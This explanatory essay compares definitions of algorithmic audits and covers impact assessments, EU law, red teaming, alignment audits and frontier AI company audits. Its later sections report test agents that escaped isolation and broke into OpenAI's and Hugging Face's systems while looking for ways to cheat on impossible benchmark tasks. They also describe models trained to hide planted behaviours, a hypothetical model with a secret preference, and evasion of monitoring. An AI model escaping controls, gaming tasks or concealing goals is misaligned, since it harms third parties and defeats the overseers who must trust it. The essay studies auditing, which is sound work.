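| Impact evaluation | Researchers, policymakers | After deployment | Evaluations of public policies | A Stanford study of Allegheny County's child welfare software |

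People called the first two "audits" and the last two "impact assessments", but the two kinds of audit have little in common. A bias audit tests one hypothesis, such as whether a system treats women worse than men, and a clean result does not show whether the system has other problems. An inspection examines the whole system and the organisation around it, but only on matters the rules cover, and it requires the organisation's cooperation or a regulator's legal powers.

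The 2021 definition includes work of all four kinds. An auditor who studies essay-marking software before a school buys it is doing a risk assessment, and one who studies it a year later is doing an impact evaluation. Either might compare the marks of two groups of students, which is a bias audit. Brown and colleagues also expected regulators to use their method to check whether systems meet legal standards, as in an inspection.

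### What the rival definitions require

*Problematic Machine Behavior* has the definition closest to the 2021 one, since both are about harm. Jack Bandy calls behaviour "problematic" if it causes or could cause harm, and a system "public" if it is in commercial use or in a setting such as policing or education. Of the 62 audits he reviewed, 29 mainly concerned distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, and 21 concerned discrimination.

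Under his definition, he excluded 13 studies because the system was not public-facing, and nine because they examined how people experience a system instead of testing it. Interviews with students about the essay software would presumably be excluded for the second reason. The 2021 definition has no such restriction, and for some harms, such as lost confidence, interviews may be the best evidence available.

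Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit mainly by its purpose, which is to hold someone accountable. The auditor independently assesses a specific target against stated expectations. They interpret most of these conditions broadly. Auditors may work for the company that built the system, provided they are separate from its engineers. The expectations may be as precise as a numerical threshold or as vague as a set of ethical principles. The target, however, must be a real product, model or dataset, so a study of fairness in the abstract is not an audit. Their examples include workshops about child welfare algorithms with affected families and front-line staff, which Bandy would probably have excluded.

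Defining an audit by its purpose is hard to apply in practice because readers often have to guess the purpose. Birhane and colleagues allow the purpose to be implicit. They collected academic audits of products, models and algorithms, and only 14% of the abstracts contained the word "accountability". Under a purpose-based definition, two researchers could run the same test on the same hiring tool, and only one would have performed an audit if their purposes differed.

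Lam and colleagues define audits much more strictly. In their criterion audit, an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other framework. They argue that an audit must reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that the people relying on it know how to act. An impact assessment, by contrast, can end with a ranked list of concerns.

| | Brown and colleagues | *Problematic Machine Behavior* | Birhane and colleagues | Lam and colleagues |
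|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor looks for | Harm to rights and interests, and its source | Harmful or potentially harmful behaviour | A gap between a system and stated expectations | Failure to meet written requirements |
| Independence | Not required | Not required | Separation from the engineers | No contract, or strict safeguards |
| Required result | An assessment | Findings from evidence | A basis for holding someone accountable | An outcome for each criterion and overall |
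| Is *Gender Shades* an audit? | Only in part | Yes | Yes | No |

*Gender Shades* does not meet the last definition because its researchers had no formal access to the companies' systems and did not check them against written requirements. Lam and colleagues accept that such work can expose flaws and shame companies into fixing them, but they reserve "audit" for work closer to an accountant's.

### How a criterion audit works

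A criterion, in this method, is a condition that the auditor can verify or observe. It has to be precise enough for an unambiguous opinion on whether the system satisfies it, and a system complies only if it satisfies all the criteria together. Lam and colleagues add four requirements:

- The criteria are standardised and public.
- The audit measures compliance with a particular framework, or provides assurance about it.
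- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation.
- The public can see at least part of the results.

The auditor first learns how the system works and the context in which it is used, usually through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor forms an initial opinion, checks that the evidence is genuine, perhaps by watching an employee repeat a calculation, and then forms a final opinion. The published report states whether the company met each criterion and the overall outcome, and a certificate records the result.

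Lam and colleagues allow the auditor to test the system directly, but in the procedure they develop, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. This is cheaper for a company with its own audit team, and it avoids the conflict that would arise if auditors had to judge the quality of their own tests. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who relies on the company's evidence is also less likely to find a problem that the company never looked for.

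Their criteria for New York City's law on hiring software partly address this weakness by requiring the company to have completed a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates risks of bias. The auditor can interview the people who wrote it. The impact assessment then serves as evidence in the audit, and the auditor decides whether the company studied the harm properly.

A criterion audit is only as good as the requirements it checks against. Lam and colleagues warn that requirements that are too broad demand little change, while overly narrow ones turn the audit into a checklist exercise. They also describe "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve of them. Auditors who demand more than the law does may lose clients to those who don't.

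### How the authors' own usage changed

Shea Brown published the definition in January 2021, and within about a month he was using "audit" differently. He and Ryan Carrier, the founder of ForHumanity, a charity that drafts rules for AI audits, wrote a guide to terminology, *Taxonomy*, dated February 2021. Carrier and Brown (2021) distinguish an audit "with a small 'a'", meaning any deep look at an algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency, from an Audit with a capital letter. In an Audit, certified and independent practitioners apply third-party rules on behalf of the public, and are liable if they wrongly declare that a company complies. Carrier and Brown thought that most AI services sold up to then were, at best, assessments or consulting, whatever their providers called them.

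In the same month, in a blog post about the January article, Brown still called its method a framework for auditing. He praised algorithmic impact assessments but counted them among the proposals that were too abstract. He seems to have regarded the ethical audit as similar to the impact assessment but more practical, so his later change of vocabulary is less abrupt than it looks.

Hasan and colleagues adopted the new taxonomy in 2022, reserving "audit" for independent evaluations and applying the old definition of "audit" to the term "ethical risk assessment". In a note to the published article, they explain that they chose "risk" over "impact" because "impact" suggests consequences that have occurred, and they also wanted to cover those that might never occur.

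They also distinguished an audit from an assurance, though Carrier and Brown explain the difference more clearly. For Carrier and Brown, assurance is the broader category, and an audit is the kind that applies rules or laws with a yes-or-no answer. Other assurances may rely on softer guidelines, such as the OECD's principles for AI. Hasan and colleagues add that these other assurances can end in a grade or a written evaluation.

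Even they did not apply the new vocabulary consistently. Their examples of audits include the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that would have made companies perform and disclose impact assessments of their own systems, which by their own test are assessments rather than audits. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, describes a later version of the bill. That version would have required companies to compare a new system with their previous way of making decisions, consult affected communities, and record both harms and benefits. These requirements are close to the impact-based definition, with a baseline added.

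Hasan and colleagues called their work an assessment for practical reasons. An assessor can cooperate with the client, fit the study to the product and advise on repairs, whereas an auditor has to keep some distance from the client. There were also few settled criteria for an auditor to apply. They acknowledged that even a published assessment does not offer the same assurance of independence and objectivity as a third-party audit.

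By 2024, Lam and colleagues were citing the 2021 article as an example of "qualitative assessments of risks or impacts". They still listed it among emerging efforts to perform audits, but they no longer treated it as the model for an audit.

### Does the 2021 definition describe an impact assessment?

The later work of Brown and his colleagues supplies the materials for an argument against their original definition:

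1. An audit judges a system against a standard that someone set beforehand.
2. An independent auditor carries it out.
3. It ends in a verdict.
4. The impact-based definition requires none of these things.
5. The definition therefore describes an impact assessment and not an audit.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because a definition that doesn't require independence still allows it. Suppose a regulator hires an outside investigator to examine a hiring tool. The investigator announces in advance how many additional wrongful rejections would be unacceptable, measures them, traces their cause and reports that the tool has exceeded the limit. This investigation meets the 2021 definition, and it is also independent, applies a standard and reaches a verdict.

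The argument depends on the assumption that open-ended studies are internal and independent ones are narrow. Bogen treats the breadth of an evaluation and the independence of the evaluator as separate scales, and either an internal or an independent evaluator could conduct a broad or narrow evaluation of the essay software.

| | Open-ended question | Fixed question |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor investigates | Staff ask students and teachers about any problem they have noticed | Staff compare error rates with the vendor's own limit |
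| An outsider investigates | A university team follows up whatever it finds | An accredited auditor checks the software against a regulation |

The premises do support the weaker conclusion that the definition covers ordinary impact assessments as well as some audits. If the premises are true, that would still be a defect in a definition of "audit".

#### A standard set beforehand

A defender of the definition can reply that rights are a standard. The right not to suffer discrimination exists before an audit begins, and a system that infringes it has failed to meet an obligation. Birhane and colleagues could accept this, since they allow moral as well as legal expectations. Lam and colleagues would find this standard too vague, because an auditor cannot determine from the right alone how large a difference between two groups infringes it.

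The reply also covers only half of the definition, because applicants who lose a fair competition suffer a setback, but their rights are not infringed. A baseline can show that a tool leaves applicants worse off, but not how much worse is too much. Bogen recommends that evaluators decide this before they run the test, by stating which results would be acceptable or a cause for concern. An auditor who follows this advice has a standard, but the 2021 definition does not supply it.

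Written standards can also leave plenty of room for dispute. Bogen describes how a monitor examined whether Upstart, an American lending company, could use an equally accurate model with less disparate impact, meaning a smaller disadvantage for some groups. The monitor and the company agreed on the question but reached an impasse over how to account for statistical uncertainty.

#### Independence

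Independence matters a great deal to anyone who must rely on a report without being able to check it, but it is less clear that it belongs in the definition of an audit. A company that sends its own hiring tool identical CVs under different names runs the same test as an outside researcher, and may well have better data. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls both of these bias audits. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) classes both impact assessments and bias audits as "risk assurance" tools, for which it does not strictly require independence. Even Carrier and Brown's taxonomy includes an internal audit, by a unit that serves the organisation but works independently within it.

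Writers who require independence disagree about what it means. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", while Lam and colleagues accept an auditor whom the company pays if there are rigorous safeguards. Carrier and Brown allow the audit fee but no other income from the same company. The same evaluator could therefore be independent by one definition but not by another.

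Brown and colleagues' definition of an audit does not require the auditor to be independent. They deliberately set aside the question of who should perform audits, though they wrote in 2021 that third-party ethical assessments were "clearly sorely needed".

#### A verdict

Carrier and Brown's remarks on liability give the best reason to require a verdict. If an auditor declares that a company complies and the declaration turns out to be false, the people who relied on it may have a claim. Carrier and Brown cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose liability over Enron and WorldCom effectively bankrupted it. An assessor who only lists concerns has made no such declaration, so it would be hard to sue over a concern the list left out.

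But a verdict need not be about compliance. The claim "This tool wrongly rejects more qualified people in group B than the recruiters did" is also true or false. The 2021 definition invites this kind of finding but has no rule for turning it into a pass or a fail.

Lam and colleagues think people need an outcome, such as a pass or fail, in order to act. Buyers and regulators often do, but the companies tested in *Gender Shades* acted without one. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that when researchers repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Publicity and comparison with competitors probably prompted these changes.

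A pass may also mean very little. New York's law requires hiring software to be audited but not to pass. Financial auditors have four defined types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which they explain why they are giving no opinion. Lam and colleagues admit that algorithm auditors have no widely accepted equivalent, so readers may not know what to do with the result.

#### Harms that nobody foresaw

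Another defence of the 2021 definition is that a fixed list of criteria leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee. In the earlier hiring example, for instance, human recruiters wrongly rejected 30% of the qualified applicants in each group, or 300 of the 1,000. Suppose a new tool wrongly rejects 40% in each group. Counting only qualified applicants, the impact ratio is 1, so the tool meets a criterion that no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest. Yet it wrongly rejects 400 people, 100 more than the recruiters did.

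Open-ended studies can also reveal things nobody would have thought to list. Bogen mentions one in which social scientists worked with the developers of healthcare software to see what happened when a hospital adopted it. They found that nurses played an important part in interpreting its recommendations and passing them on, which a test of the software's accuracy alone would have missed.

The same freedom helps an organisation that does not want to find problems. Bogen warns that a company conducting an open-ended assessment can avoid or play down the topics most awkward for its products, then cite the incomplete result as a reason to go ahead. A fixed list at least makes it obvious when the company has skipped something.

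This defence is a good reason to investigate harm without a fixed list, but not to call the investigation an audit. A defender of the narrower usage could accept all of it and recommend doing both the investigation and an audit. The 2021 definition is best read as stating what an evaluator should investigate. Whether the result deserves the trust people place in an audit depends on who did the work and how they reached their conclusions, which the definition does not specify. Anyone who uses the definition should therefore say who paid the auditor, which thresholds were set beforehand and what the result commits the auditor to.

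### Assessments and audits in European law

Legislators do not always distinguish the terms. The German Marshall Fund warned that "audit" in a law may mean either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous independent review. The main European instruments are easier to compare by who does the work and what it results in.

| Instrument | Who carries it out | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
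| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The platform | Categories of risk named in the Act | An account of the risks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An independent auditor whom the platform pays | The platform's obligations | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| AI Act, conformity assessment | The provider or, for some systems, an outside body | Requirements for high-risk systems | The system conforms or does not |
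| AI Act, Article 27 | The organisation using the system | Fundamental rights | An account of the risks and planned safeguards |
| HUDERIA | The organisation or public body applying the method | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A plan to reduce the risks |

The Digital Services Act requires both an assessment and an audit. Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess their own risks, including those to Charter rights. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks every year whether the platforms have met their obligations, including the duty to make that assessment. Bogen reports that the platform must give the auditor all the data necessary for the audit. Unless the audit opinion is entirely positive, the auditor must also suggest improvements and a deadline.

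"Risk" means different things in the two articles. A platform assessing risk under Article 34 might ask whether its video feed keeps teenagers awake. The auditor's rules refer to three risks, all about reaching the wrong conclusion on compliance, which are listed by Bogen and also by Lam and colleagues. Inherent risk is the danger that a service breaks the rules because of what it is and how people use it. Control risk is the danger that the company's internal checks miss a misstatement, and detection risk is the danger that the auditor misses it too.

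A platform could therefore receive a positive opinion while its feed still kept teenagers awake, if it had assessed the problem properly and taken the measures the Act required. Bogen doubts that the audits will lead to suitable changes as long as nobody has set concrete expectations for how platforms should deal with particular risks. Lam and colleagues find the same weakness in criterion audits with very broad requirements.

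The EU's AI Act doesn't call either of its main evaluations an audit. A conformity assessment checks whether the provider of a high-risk system has put in place measures such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. For many systems the provider may do the assessment itself, in which case it has a standard and a verdict but no independent auditor. Lam and colleagues mention other researchers' argument that it should still count as auditing.

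Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems, including public authorities, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed and what the organisation will do if they are. Bogen describes this as comparing the likely harms with the rights in the EU's Charter. Rights supply a standard here, as the defender of the 2021 definition suggested, but the organisation assesses itself and nobody has to declare a pass or a fail.

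This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for hiring or for deciding on public benefits. Article 27 concerns these systems, so it should apply from the earlier date.

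HUDERIA is non-binding guidance adopted in 2024 by the committee on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its users first look for risk factors in a system's purpose, design and deployment. They then consult people who may be affected, judge how serious the possible harms are and draw up a plan to prevent or reduce them. Of the five instruments, it comes closest to the 2021 definition, because it covers the circumstances that produce a harm as well as the harm itself. The Council of Europe calls it a risk and impact assessment.

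## How an audit differs from benchmarks, red teaming and audits of AI companies

Companies that build large language models also evaluate them using benchmarks, which score a model on fixed tasks, and red teams, which try to make it misbehave. Alignment auditors look for unwanted goals or tendencies in a model, and a proposal from January 2026 would have auditors examine the companies themselves. Any of these can produce evidence of harm, but to meet the impact-based definition of an audit, an evaluation must also identify an affected person, a right or interest, and a cause.

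| Practice | What it measures | Affected person and interest | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Share of fixed tasks done correctly | Usually none | None |
| Red teaming | Whether testers can provoke bad behaviour | Only if the testers start from someone's situation | An input that triggers the behaviour |
| Alignment audit | Whether a model has an unwanted goal or habit | Usually none | A goal or habit that could lead to harm |
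| Frontier AI audit | Whether a company's safety claims are true and its practices meet standards | Indirectly, through categories of risk | Weak controls or decisions, if the auditor finds any |

### Benchmarks and red teaming

A model that answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly gets the same score whether its errors are ones that would kill patients or ones that any nurse would notice. The hospital algorithm would have scored well on a benchmark for predicting costs, although the choice to predict costs led to the harm.

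A benchmark score becomes evidence in an audit when someone connects it to a use of the system. Like a benchmark, *Gender Shades* scored software on a fixed set of photographs. Its results mattered because companies were selling that software and because the paper reported errors separately for darker-skinned women.

Bogen describes red teaming as adversarial testing to elicit problematic outputs or vulnerabilities, and distinguishes two purposes. One is to discover harms that nobody foresaw, which takes a broad mix of testers using the system freely in realistic situations. The other is to find out whether a particular safeguard holds, which takes specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. Take Tessa, the chatbot that gave harmful dieting advice to users of an eating disorders charity. To discover harms, the charity could have asked people who had recovered from eating disorders to chat with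 it as they would have when they were ill. To test a safeguard, it could have hired someone skilled at getting calorie targets past a filter.

The first exercise comes much closer to the 2021 definition, because the testers know whose health is at stake. The second measures how often attacks succeed, which is different from how often users come to harm. If the specialist succeeds in 40 attempts out of 100, ordinary users might still see such advice only once in 10,000 conversations. They might also see it more often than the specialist does, since people with eating disorders frequently ask about food.

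A red team usually identifies a cause only in the weak sense. It can report the prompt that produced the advice, and an engineer can block that prompt without learning why the model responded as it did. A red team's failure to find problems is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the testers' skill. Still, red teaming suits one part of the 2021 method. Brown and colleagues wanted auditors to score a system's potential for misuse and abuse, and trying to abuse it seems the obvious way to do that.

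### Alignment audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Urman and colleagues report Mittelstadt's distinction between functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, and impact audits, which examine its outputs for biases and other distortions. Under this distinction, alignment auditing is mostly functionality auditing.

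In a 2025 exercise, teams with different levels of access looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team that could examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data found the objective, but a team that could only send prompts and read the replies did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). The successful team could look for traces of how the model had acquired the objective, as well as for signs of it in conversation. But the comparison does not show whether access to the weights or the data made the difference, and the successful team may have been more skilled. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that an AI investigator did best with tools that did not require access to a model's internals.

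Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for such exercises. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, then trained it not to admit to that behaviour. The investigator questions a model, makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any guess names the behaviour. It does not have to work out who the behaviour would harm. This would be easy for some of the behaviours, since a model that invents citations can mislead anyone who relies on them. It is much less clear whose interests suffer when a model opposes AI regulation, which is another of the 14.

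#### A bad goal that has hurt nobody

Suppose a city uses a language model to recommend which supplier's bid to accept, and an alignment auditor discovers that the model secretly favours one supplier. So far, one bid has always been clearly the best, and the model has recommended it every time, as it would have without the hidden preference. On the counterfactual account, then, nobody is worse off.

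The preference may still have infringed a right, just as the Austrian postal company's secret political profiles wronged people who might never have noticed any loss. If the vendor promised the city impartial advice, the city didn't get it, even though the advice was good. This argument applies only if there is a real customer, because nobody is owed impartial advice from a model that hasn't been deployed.

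A hidden goal is therefore best reported as a possible cause of harm. An alignment auditor may find such a goal without showing that it harms anyone, whereas *Gender Shades* found a disparity but did not identify its cause. To test for harm, the auditor of the city's model could give it 100 pairs of nearly equal bids. If the favoured supplier won 70 of them, and only 50 after engineers had removed the preference, rival suppliers could expect to lose about 20 contracts in every 100 close contests because of the preference.

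An auditor doesn't have to wait for victims when a model's goal might lead to a disaster, because the 2021 method also covers possible harms. However, it is hard to estimate how likely those harms are. A long record of good behaviour is evidence that most systems will keep behaving well, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that behaves well until the right opportunity arises. An auditor who can't create that opportunity in a test should say that the likelihood is unknown.

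### Auditing the company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose an audit much closer to an accountant's. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best available. Independent auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. A claim might be a figure for the computing power used in training, or a statement that a safeguard works.

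An audit of an AI company mainly examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the company's overall risk. An auditor might test the public chatbot thoroughly while a more dangerous model runs inside the company. A model that is safe in conversation may become unsafe when engineers connect it to other software. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

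Brown and colleagues looked beyond the computation for a similar reason, but they focused on the loan officer who uses the score, while Brundage and colleagues focus on the developer's hardware, safety culture and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only use other developers' models, so their audits would not cover the bank. They expect separate assessments to examine particular uses.

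People's interests come back in through the four categories of risk that the auditor should cover:

- Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, fraud and the development of weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour includes a system's permanently deleting someone's critical files.
- Information security covers the theft of models and of users' data, among other things.
- Emergent social phenomena include emotional dependence on a chatbot and the facilitation of self-harm.

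Each category involves people who could be hurt, but the auditor checks what the company says and does about the risk. In an invented example, a company says its chatbot offers a helpline number in 99% of conversations in which a user mentions self-harm, and the auditor's tests confirm this. If there are a million such conversations a year, the user gets no number in 10,000 of them. An auditor following the 2021 definition would want to know what happened to those users, and whether the number helped the others.

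Standards are also least developed for the most personal harms. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with companies' own policies, state laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three sources fully covered information security. The policies and the EU code only partly covered emergent social phenomena, and the state laws did not cover them at all. An auditor can still verify a company's claims about emotional dependence, but may have few standards for judging its practices.

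The proposal by Brundage and colleagues leaves out some harms. They checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered everything except incidents without frontier AI, such as those involving self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. They also excluded "structural" risks, including the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI. An auditor who counts society at large as a stakeholder would find those risks harder to exclude.

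#### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information about it | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
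| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

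They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026, only the first level was achievable. They count a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, among the earliest examples.

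The levels rank how far a reader can trust a conclusion, whatever its subject. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions, auditors found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, or confirmed that there were no undisclosed training runs above a certain size. These findings would be valuable, but none mentions a person who is better or worse off. The scale could help an impact auditor too, since a finding of harm can also rest on a company's word or on direct evidence.

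### The Hugging Face investigation

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review a company after a serious incident, and one occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI, models that it was testing for cybersecurity skills got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

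Goyal and colleagues use the outside investigation as an example of how little authority auditors have. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms these details but adds that OpenAI had agreed from the start to let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work.

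Other details in the same report count in the investigation's favor. OpenAI initially planned for two days, then invited the investigators back twice, with more complete data each time. The investigators received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either.

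The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

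#### Harm and cause

The break-in harmed an identifiable stakeholder. Hugging Face had an interest in the security of its systems and a right to keep intruders out, regardless of the damage. The law can require more serious harm before it applies. Goyal and colleagues report that the incident did not trigger California's reporting duty, which covers narrowly defined events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

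METR's investigators focused on what the agents did and why. The extent of the compromise at Hugging Face was outside their scope. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to attack a program through one specified weakness. METR cites an estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way. It concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of those efforts.

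This identifies a situation that gave rise to the harm, so it satisfies the weak reading of the definition's second half. The strong reading would require giving the agents only solvable tasks and seeing whether they still broke out, which the investigators could not do with the main model. The one question OpenAI had asked them to add was about the benchmark's role, and in answering it they attributed part of the cause to the test. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The benchmark may well have contributed, but an impossible task does not seem enough to explain breaking into another company, since many people get such tasks and don't do that.

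METR had earlier called for investigators to go further and ask what "motives" drove such misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

#### Was it an audit?

METR called its work an investigation. Whether it was also an audit depends on the definition.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
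|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | In part | It found a condition behind a real harm but did not assess the harm's extent |
| *Problematic Machine Behavior* | Mostly no | About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that was not in public use |
| Birhane and colleagues | Probably | Outsiders compared real models' behaviour with the limits of their assigned tasks |
| Lam and colleagues | No | There were no public criteria and no pass or fail |
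| Brundage and colleagues | No, but it was a third-party assessment | It neither verified OpenAI's claims nor judged the company against standards |

The investigation was not an audit under Brundage and colleagues' definition. The investigators were outsiders with a great deal of non-public information, but their scope expressly excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's own report, as well as the safeguards and the planned repairs. *Problematic Machine Behavior* requires a public system, which works badly here because a model that no customer can use may still reach other people's computers.

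None of the five definitions depends on the right to redact, although many readers would object to that first. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has, imposed by law if companies refuse. Such an investigator could ask Hugging Face what it had lost and have OpenAI rerun the tests with solvable tasks. Those two steps would supply most of what the investigation lacked under the 2021 definition.

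## Which audit designs can satisfy the definition

Whether an audit can meet the impact-based definition depends partly on how the auditor collects evidence. Some methods show only exposure, meaning that a system presents people with something that could harm them. Others show that people are worse off but leave the cause unknown. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five audit designs for internet platforms, and researchers still use its list as a catalogue.

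### Five designs for auditing a platform

In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. Sandvig and colleagues begin with SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines developed with IBM. Airline staff noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen and picked ranking rules that favoured American's flights, even when those were longer and more expensive. In 1984 US regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

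An audit of the code can identify a cause directly, such as a rule that moves the owner's flights up the list. It is less useful for showing harm, because an algorithm may produce harmful results only with particular data. Reddit published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and some resorted to testing it with data. Publishing code can also help spammers, which is why Reddit kept a small part secret.

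Regulators can sometimes inspect an algorithm without publishing it. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper by a forum of four UK regulators, describes how Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel comparison site. The ranking gave weight to hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions, instead of simply favouring the cheapest rates. The inspection identified a feature that could harm customers. To measure the harm, an auditor would also need to know how much more people paid than they would have if hotels had been ranked by price.

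A second design is a survey of users, who describe their normal use of a platform or share their searches and results. A survey can detect harms that leave no trace on the platform, such as lost sleep. But people misremember, and some give the answer they think they should. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% on questions such as whether someone voted. Browser plug-ins that save what people see reduce these errors. So does data donation, described in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), in which people use their GDPR rights to request their own data and then give it to researchers. Neither method establishes causation. If poorer users get worse search results, the platform may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things.

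In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to find that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 genres. Scraping works well for public information such as prices. It shows what a platform offers, but often not who sees it, so it may not even establish exposure.

Sock puppet audits come closest to the old rental test. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one respect and compares what the platform shows them. In a 2015 study of Google's advertising, accounts registered as male received more ads for high-paying jobs. Automated accounts can also explore subjects that people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status. But a bot loses nothing when it isn't shown a job ad, so the test shows only a difference in exposure. The auditor needs other evidence to show that any woman missed an opportunity because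 of it.

Sock puppets also provide only limited evidence of causes, because the auditor varies the user but doesn't change the system. If accounts that watch diet videos receive more of them, watching is a condition under which the exposure occurs, which is enough for the weak reading of the definition. But the auditor still can't tell whether an engineer should change the model's target, its training data or something else. Paired advertisements provide stronger evidence because they separate the effect of the delivery algorithm from other influences, but they don't show which component of the algorithm is responsible.

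The fifth design, the crowdsourced audit, replaces the bots with people. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising, partly because American computer crime law seemed to forbid using a bot to imitate a user but not paying a person to do the same tasks, a distinction they found absurd. European law has since become more favourable to bots. Mosnar and colleagues interpret the Digital Services Act as permitting researchers to break a platform's terms of service when they study systemic risks.

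Volunteers can also carry out audits. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) wrote software that generated advertisements and told volunteers when and how to help test them. During the 2018 US election, the volunteers posted 477 ads and found systematic errors in how Facebook and Google enforced their policies on political advertising. Like bots, volunteers who play a role in such a test have little at stake. But if they use their own accounts as they normally would, they are really exposed to the system, and the auditor can ask what happened to them next.

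Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, distinguish two kinds of black-box audit, named after a policeman on patrol and a detective. A "Bobby" audit checks whether an algorithm follows a precise rule. If a travel site says it ranks flights by price, one expensive flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the claim. A "Sherlock" audit has no such rule to check. The auditor collects many rankings, builds a model that imitates the site, and studies the model to see which factors seem to affect the ranking.

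Harm usually calls for the Sherlock approach. "Show no ads to anyone who gives their age as under nine" is easy to check, but Le Merrer and colleagues point out that "show them no shocking videos" cannot be turned into a logical formula. In a Sherlock audit, the imitation of the site's algorithm can only suggest hypotheses about causes, because it may reproduce the rankings by relying on a factor that the site ignores. If a Bobby audit finds no violations in 300 random queries, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

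### Studying people's reactions

In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) proposed a design that tests users as well as the algorithm. (This is a different Lam from the one who proposed the criterion audit.) They argue that an auditor who looks only at outputs cannot see how people interpret those outputs or change their behaviour in response.

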